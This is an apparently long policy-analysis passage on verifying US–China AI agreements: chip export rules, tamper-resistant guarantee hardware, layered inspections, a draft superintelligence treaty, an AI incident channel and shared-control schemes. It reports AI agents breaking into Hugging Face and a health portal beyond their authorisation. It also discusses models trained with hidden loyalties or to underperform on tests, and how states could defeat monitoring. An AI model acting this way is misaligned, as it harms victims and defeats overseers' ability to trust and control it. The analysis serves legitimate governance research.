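Two weeks before Nvidia's announcement, on 16 November, BIS issued a rule about Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

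If a data centre's operator will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows a licence is required. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. This version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional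 push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

None of this shows that the H20 had a back door, and Nvidia has disclosed what Fleet Intelligence does. But Beijing has good reason not to accept data from Nvidia's chips as neutral evidence in a dispute with Washington. American officials decide what information to seek about the chips, and an American company collects it. An accurate report that 1,000 chips are in Malaysia helps Washington enforce its export rules, but Beijing learns nothing from it about American data centres. Washington would have the same objection to statements signed by a Huawei chip.

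The trade is also shrinking. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, and in November that it had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip Washington allowed it to ship to China. As Chinese developers use fewer American chips, Washington can learn less about Chinese AI from any feature in those chips.

### A chip that both sides could check

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that would not require either government to trust the other's manufacturers. Each device would contain an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor, all sealed inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The designers would publish the plans and software for anyone to examine.

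The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions going in and out, and part of the AI chip's internal state. It can encrypt the results and sign statements about them. Suppose two states agree to limit the computation used to train any one model, and a company trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its chip, and the processors combine their counts into one signed statement that the total was below the limit. Outsiders don't learn the exact total or anything about the data or the weights.

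If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this mechanism to have no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The simplest flexHEG would only verify claims, but the signatories could also program it to enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that went over the limit. To keep the rules and security software current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it received an update every three months or so. If one government controlled those updates, it would have the kind of kill switch that Nvidia condemned. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several states to sign each update. No single state could then impose a rule,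 but a state that refused to sign might be able to hold up an update the others needed.

Under one proposal, the builder of an advanced AI could install it on flexHEG machines that another state controls. That state could use the AI privately, and the builder could not revoke its access. The builder would know that the state could not copy the weights, alter the model or remove its safeguards. A Chinese ministry, for example, could keep using an American model even if Washington ordered another suspension like that of Anthropic's Fable, and Washington would not see the ministry's questions.

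The ministry would still have only black-box access to the model. The device could run an agreed test on the weights, but nobody yet has a reliable test for disloyalty. Petrie and colleagues note that it is very difficult to design tests that work on a model trained to perform badly on them.

They are confident that some version of the device is feasible. They expect the enclosure and software to take several years to develop, and think early versions may have to compromise on security.

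### Who would watch the factory

Publishing the design does not prove that it is safe. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have long suspected the NSA of secretly weakening two published American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival states design the device together and justify every choice to one another. A back door would then be harder to include, because its designer would have to give an innocent reason for it.

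If the two sides could not work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain one of each and lock if their outputs differed, so each side would need to trust only its own processor. They could also make separate enclosures and put one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Other countries could trust the device too, unless they suspected the two sides of colluding. But a fault in either processor would stop the machine, a serious drawback for a state that wants a service nobody can interrupt.

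The factory would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, background checks on workers and a permanent representative of each bloc at the site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. An international body would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that no buyer could count on receiving a particular batch.

Inspectors would also pick about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing, which might include photographing its circuits in detail. If 1,000 devices in a large shipment were compromised, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 3,000 compromised devices, it would be 95%. Sampling is much less likely to catch any if only a handful are compromised, so Aarne and Petrie would combine it with tamper-evident packaging, a registry of chips and the work of national intelligence agencies.

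A flexHEG agreement would be much more demanding than Britain's arrangement with Huawei. It would need both American and Chinese officials wherever the guarantee processors were made, while Britain never had inspectors in the factories where Huawei's suppliers made its chips.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEGs as one option among many and look for a combination of checks that would still work if one of them failed. They give the verifier four tasks: to confirm that a state has accurately described its large computing projects, that those projects follow the agreed rules, that its known data centres are not running other large projects, and that it has no undeclared large data centres.

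They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Does it need new technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep a record of their own activity for confidential analysis | Yes, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides read the data that passes between chips | Yes, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
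| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure activity, and verifiers repeat part of the declared work | Yes, including sensors and secure computers for the repeats |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | No, though better lie detection might help |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | No |

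FlexHEGs appear in the second layer. Engineers could add some versions of network taps and sensors to existing data centres without replacing the AI chips.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and concluded that all six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence. But they judge that states will probably be able to defeat the three technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The other three could provide some assurance sooner, although nobody knows how much. The assurance from a whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. These conclusions come from published research and 18 expert interviews. For the technical layers, they rest mostly on outlined designs rather than tests of finished equipment.

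Several mediocre layers of verification can add up to a strong system. If three layers each caught 60% of violations and failed independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice, their failures would often be related. A government that can frighten its engineers into lying in interviews can probably also frighten them out of becoming whistleblowers, so those two layers together may catch few more violations than one alone. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state planning to cheat would look for the task the verifier does worst, so excellent checks on declared data centres would not compensate for a poor search for undeclared ones.

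### Repeating part of a training run

In the sensor layer, verifiers check a declared training run by repeating some of it. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. It records hashes of these copies, the data and the code so that it cannot change them later. The verifier chooses some segments at random, and a secure computer repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each segment and compares the result with the next saved copy. Nobody can repeat a whole run exactly, but small differences in the arithmetic have much less time to grow within a short segment.

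If the developer has misreported 1% of the segments, repeating 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300, the same calculation as for Hugging Face's log and the plutonium containers). The verifier needs to repeat about 300 however long the run is. If the run had 100,000 segments of equal length, that would take 0.3% of the original computation.

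The calculation assumes that:

- the developer fixes its records before the verifier chooses, and cannot predict the choice;
- repeating a misreported segment always exposes it (if this worked only half the time, the probability would fall to 78%);
- honest segments always match closely enough to pass;
- both sides trust the computer that repeats the work.

The secure computer would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using small clusters of machines that both sides can guard. The clusters would take in large amounts of data but release only a short verdict, much like the information barriers used in inspections of plutonium.

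Repeating segments also tests only the training that the developer has declared. The power meters are meant to detect undeclared training. If a data centre used far more electricity than the declared work needed, the verifier would ask what else had been running there.

If only 0.1% of the segments were false, 300 repeats would have a 26% chance of finding one. Missing them hardly matters for a limit on the size of a training run, because leaving out 0.1% of the work barely changes the total. But it would matter a great deal if the false segments had taught the model a hidden loyalty, and researchers have planted such behaviour with a small amount of additional training. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation and say their methods suit a rule about 90% of a model's training data better than one about all of it.

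### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would use checks of this kind. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. People could still use existing AI.

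The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is fewer than the largest runs of 2025 used. States would have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic. The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

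MIRI believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. It acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

The checks would have to be quick as well as accurate, since a cheating state might gain a decisive lead before it was caught. Using a simple model, Petrie and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive agreement would be stable if cheating is detected early enough to leave the cheater with at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and states regard winning as no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

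A short calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than keeping the agreement. If earlier detection cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. But a government that thought winning was three times as good as keeping the agreement would value cheating at 1.35 even then. Better monitoring could not deter that government unless it also made detection much faster.

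### Proving absence and proving loyalty

To verify that nobody is building a superintelligence, inspectors would mostly count chips, measure electricity use and calculate how much computation took place. They could do much of this without understanding how an AI works. With current methods, a violation would also have to be large, so random samples would have a good chance of finding it.

If a superintelligence already existed, a state relying on it could still use hardware to confirm that the right model was running and that nobody had altered it. Baker and colleagues add that a state promised access to a developer's best model could verify that the developer had no better one. Without this check, a developer could offer its rivals an honest AI while keeping a stronger one for itself.

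Loyalty is different because the hardware cannot measure it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The guarantee processor can record every step of the search, but that record cannot show whether someone intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Similarly, if a superintelligence recommended a trade policy to Beijing, the chip could sign an accurate record of the calculation regardless of whether the recommendation served China or the United States.

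A mistake would also probably do less harm under a ban than with a shared superintelligence. If inspectors enforcing a ban missed a training run slightly above the limit, the resulting model would probably be only slightly stronger than the permitted ones, and they would have other chances to discover the project before it produced a superintelligence. If examiners missed a hidden loyalty in a finished superintelligence, officials might rely on that system for years. The hardware proposals are therefore much closer to making a ban verifiable than to making a shared system trustworthy.

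### Hidden facilities, better algorithms and abuse

The most obvious objection to a ban is that a government might build a secret data centre. Supporters reply that inspectors could track chips from the factories that make them. Aarne and Petrie would register both the factories and the chips, while intelligence agencies looked for anything missing. They admit that small numbers of unregistered chips would remain, but expect the most powerful models to need far more.

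The American experience with export controls is discouraging. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but American officials were still arguing in November 2026 about whether the department had acted too slowly, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A treaty would give inspectors rights that export officials lack, and the inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating. However, they would need Beijing's permission to enter China's own chip factories, which they would have to monitor as closely as Nvidia's suppliers.

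Inspections alone cannot solve the problem of better algorithms. If improved methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after five years a training run at MIRI's limit would produce a model that would originally have needed 32 times that limit. Baker and colleagues agree that limits on computing power probably cannot hold back a particular ability forever. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms. MIRI's ban on research addresses the problem directly, but a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder to detect than a building full of chips, so inspectors would have to depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

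Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. Without that requirement, a government could use its control of the chips against political opponents or foreign competitors. They also argue that devices which only verify claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. This is a better response to Nvidia's objection to kill switches than to worries about surveillance.

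Baker and colleagues would limit surveillance by monitoring only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, far below the about 750 in the American export rule, would not exempt most of them. A lower threshold makes a secret project harder to hide but gives inspectors access to many more people's work.

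The layers that rely on people carry their own risks. Governments could misuse improved lie detectors, and a state might punish employees who reported its violations. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential reporting channels with protection against retaliation. Both governments would first have to let their engineers disclose secret projects to inspectors who might include citizens of the rival state.

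## The US–China dialogue on superintelligence

The proposed agreements on AI chips would need inspectors, secure computers and years of research. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents.

### The Geneva talks and their revival

Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their foreign ministers set up the talks when they met in Beijing on 26 April 2024. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May, led on the Chinese side by the foreign ministry and on the American side by the White House National Security Council and the State Department. The delegations never met again, according to World Journal. In their statements after Geneva, the Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions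 on their AI industry.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would establish best practices and keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. Rivals can easily share the second aim, because a government can want to keep powerful AI from criminals without trusting its rival.

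### Two names for one technology

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents".

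The American term "SI" is misleading here because it covers advanced AI in general, so a serious fault in a model that is already on sale could be an "SI incident". Trump prefers the term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

Beijing's list of outcomes includes an "AI dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法*. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, "superintelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American term.

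The difference in wording is probably harmless, since the two accounts otherwise agree about the dialogue and the channel. But American officials announced an agreement on terminology that the Chinese government did not confirm, and they have since done the same on a more important subject.

### What was added in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to bdnews24 (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

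Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Yang and Wang, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). It reported that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used "super intelligence", the American term, for Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. It did not mention military AI or an exchange of testing practices.

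The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced in September | Announced in September |
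| Channel for incidents | Announced in September | Announced in September |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to "super intelligence" | China respects the American term but uses "artificial intelligence" |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it | Not mentioned after Shenzhen |
| People in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders had agreed | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

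Only the first two rows show a commitment that both governments have published in similar words. It is also unclear whether the "next exchange" has taken place. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Xinhua's account of that meeting describes no separate expert session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the main business left for that meeting is tariff cuts and the trade truce.

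### People in military decisions

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways that do not quite match. He first said that people should take part in any military decision AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

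Both armed forces have reasons to want a loose definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Liao supports the understanding but warns that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

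A rival would find it very hard to tell from outside whether a person had really considered a strike that software recommended. An officer who studies the recommendation for an hour and one who approves it after two seconds give the same order, and the rival sees only the strike. Inspectors could confirm before a war that the software waits for a person's approval, but its owner could remove that step afterwards. An understanding to keep people involved could still be useful if each side wants to avoid an accidental war and would keep them involved in its own interest. It would then work without verification, much as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does.

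### What would trigger a notice

The incident channel is the most practical part of the arrangement, but the governments have published almost nothing about it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Bessent had given some indication before the summit, when he said the two sides had discussed agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

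In another article, VOA asked several American specialists what might trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, now at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

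These thresholds would produce very different channels. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the victims had been Chinese, both cases would have met Triolo's test, but neither would clearly have met Chan's, because stolen credentials or exposed records don't necessarily cause serious harm. A low threshold could give officials too many minor reports to handle, while a high one would exclude the near misses they could learn most from.

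Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has good reason to report an accident whose effects have crossed the border, because its rival might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. It has less reason to report one that stayed inside a laboratory, because its rival would mainly learn what the laboratory is building. It is very unlikely to announce its own attacks, though it might warn of an attack by criminals.

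Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. Without them, Washington might call an event a "loss of control" while Beijing files the same kind of event as an ordinary software fault, and a notice would then be of little use. Shared terms would also make it easier to show that a government had failed to report something it should have, but they would not help anyone discover the unreported event.

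### From the company to the rival government

Before one country could notify the other of an incident, the developer would have to notice what its AI had done and tell its own government, and officials there would have to decide whether the incident met the threshold. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thought the staff could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

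Of the two existing institutes, the American centre is at least a government office, while China's association is a network of institutions with no power to make companies report. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, and such a message might travel faster through those channels.

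Domestic reporting rules can be slow. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require some operators to report within an hour, but they were written for network security in general. Neither deadline helps if the company has not noticed the incident. OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so an American official would have had nothing to tell Beijing before then, even with a perfect communication channel.

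Losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice 70% of serious incidents and report 80% of those to their government, which passes on 75% of the reports. The rival would hear about 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of serious incidents. A year without reports through the channel would therefore be poor evidence that no serious incidents had occurred.

### What a notice would prove

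The most important statement in many notices would be that the incident was an accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose could falsely claim the same thing.

Suppose Beijing thinks an AI attack from the United States is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a notice calling the attack an accident after 90% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks. Out of 100 attacks of each kind, Beijing would receive 90 honest notices and 60 false ones, so a notice would lower its estimate of the chance that an attack was deliberate from 50% to 40%.

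A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much better evidence of an accident, because a deliberate attacker who sends one loses the advantage of being undetected. If Washington sent such warnings after half of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, receiving one would lower Beijing's suspicion to 5 in 55, or 9%. Both governments therefore have a strong reason to invest in detecting incidents quickly.

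Technical details in the notice would help too, because the victim could check them against its own records, such as the log Hugging Face had. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could watch for launches with its own satellites, so it did not have to rely on the other's notices. But a government can check a notice about an AI incident only if it can investigate the incident, and an agent that enters a network quietly may leave nothing for it to find.

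The details that make a notice convincing are also the ones a government would most want to keep secret. A full account might identify an unreleased model, show how well it can attack software, and describe a flaw that has not yet been repaired on other networks. Britain's inspectors faced a similar problem when they withheld details of some flaws from Huawei until operators had protected their networks. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could start with a short warning that lists the affected systems and the steps to stop the attack, and leave the explanation for later.

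### Trump, Xi and the sceptics

Trump's position has shifted with his audience. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. But Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation, but after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

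These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international rules but would accept a few limits agreed with Xi. He has not said what the limits would be. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal restrictions, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

Bessent treats AI safety and competition with China as separate issues. He told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead, and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. Chinese officials find it harder to separate the two, because the United States tries to stay ahead partly by limiting China's access to chips. The Commerce Department issued its latest export rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries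 both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Xi has called for human control, but he has not publicly said which people should have it or how another country would know that they did. An American superintelligence that secretly obeyed officials in Washington would be under human control, but it would also be the kind of system Beijing fears.

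Some American specialists doubt that the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thought cooperation was harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also set a modest goal, which was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

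After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful than McGuire, describing the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. McGuire's view fits the record better so far. In the two and a half years since Geneva, the two governments have moved from one meeting about AI risks to a plan for more meetings and a channel with no published rules. But the earlier talks lapsed after one session, so continuing the new ones would be progress.

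### The five checks

The published terms of the dialogue provide for none of the five checks that a relying state would want.

| What the relying state wants to know | What the dialogue offers |
|---|---|
| Which model is running | Nothing |
| How the builder trained it | Nothing |
| How it behaves and whom it serves | Possible notices after serious incidents, and possibly an exchange of testing methods |
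| Whether anyone alters it later | Nothing |
| Whether the checker is honest | Nothing, since there is no checker |

The third row is less encouraging than it looks, because the incidents most likely to reach the channel are conspicuous ones, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network. A hidden loyalty would appear as advice that slightly favoured the builder, which nobody would report as an incident. If the builder had planted the loyalty, the builder's government might be the least likely to disclose it.

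An exchange of testing practices could do more if it went beyond presentations. American and Chinese examiners could each describe how they look for hidden behaviour, then apply the same method to a published model with a planted fault and compare their findings. Each side would learn how far it could trust the other's results without having to give the other access to its secret models or reveal its test questions.

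## Plans for one AI owned or designed by both sides

While the two governments discuss incidents and testing practices, some researchers have proposed that states build or own an advanced AI together. A state that helped build the system could put its own engineers on the project instead of learning about it only through inspections. Their model is often Intelsat, an organisation that states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

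### Intelsat's partners and rivals

The United States founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries, although it had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and that the telephone company AT&T would probably have neglected those countries if it had built the system instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable intellectual work.

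Members' votes depended on how much they used the system, so the United States started with 60.1%. New members would dilute that share, but it could never fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes, and therefore some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

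The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. In 1971 it and eight socialist allies set up their own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when its relations with Washington had improved and the Americans no longer had a majority of the votes. Five years earlier, the American defence secretary had objected to selling China a ground station because it might help the Chinese army communicate.

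Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multinational project in a strategically important technology. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will share ownership with its allies when it benefits. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, since one of America's two main rivals joined 13 years late and the other built its own system. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to modernise the hotline between their leaders with two satellite links, one through Intelsat and one through Soviet satellites, so neither side had to depend on the other's system for its most important messages.

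Intelsat's members also had less to fear than the users of a shared AI would. They could tell whether a call had gone through, they could encrypt anything they wanted to keep private, and they didn't rely on the satellites for advice.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give up control first. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would dispose of them once inspections and penalties were in place, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, which would have required the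 United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviets were building. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The builder of a superintelligence would face a similar dispute if it offered to share control only after its rivals had stopped their own projects.

### An Intelsat for AI

Most designs for a joint AI project start with America's allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come in the last of his five phases.

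The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would stop training their most advanced models outside the project.

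The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of what is needed to decrypt them. Decryption would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. MacAskill includes these measures to stop the United States from seizing the system once it worked, though he proposes splitting control of the weights only if it is technically feasible.

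Choosing the AI's aims would count as a major decision and require two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty suggests the rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

MacAskill would let China join, but not as a founder, because he assumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for Beijing to take part. A country that stayed outside could still receive a share of the profits and cheap, restricted access to the AI if it did not train very large models. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

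The voting rules would give China little influence. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%, which together is just above the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If the founders agreed, they could choose the AI's aims over the objections of all other countries and companies, which together could hold at most 33%. China would also have no part of the decryption key and no kill switch, so it would have to trust the promise about its sovereignty much as it would have to trust a promise from an American company.

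MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. He defends it as possibly the only way to get the United States to accept real international control. That is a reasonable argument for the project as a check on American power, but it gives China no reason to rely on the resulting AI.

### Any three of five

A fairer arrangement might divide control among the United States, China and three other countries, such as Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland. At least three of the five would have to agree before the model could run. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing control in this way in 1979.

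Suppose the secret key that decrypts the weights is 7. (A real key would be an enormous number.) A computer chooses a random curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

It gives each country one point on the curve and erases everything else:

| Country | Position *x* | Share *f*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 12 |
| China | 2 | 21 |
| Brazil | 3 | 34 |
| Singapore | 4 | 51 |
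| Switzerland | 5 | 72 |

Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of the points, so three countries can combine their shares, work out the curve and find its value at zero. Two countries can't, because many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems do the arithmetic so that every possible key is equally likely to someone with only two shares. The model's machines could apply the same rule to changes by accepting a new version only with signatures from three countries.

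Five countries can form ten groups of three. Four of those groups exclude the United States and four exclude China, so neither rival has a veto. The designers could require both rivals and one other country to agree, but then either rival could stop the service by refusing. A compromise would let any three countries keep the existing version running but require both rivals to approve a change. A rival exploiting a flaw in the model could then block the repair.

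Divided keys also work only if the people who hold them are independent. To change the model secretly, the United States would need the help of two of the other four countries. If each had a 10% chance of giving in to American pressure, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would give in would be about 5%. If each had a 30% chance, the chance of at least two giving in would be about 35%. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would need five of the other eight founders, and all eight are its allies.

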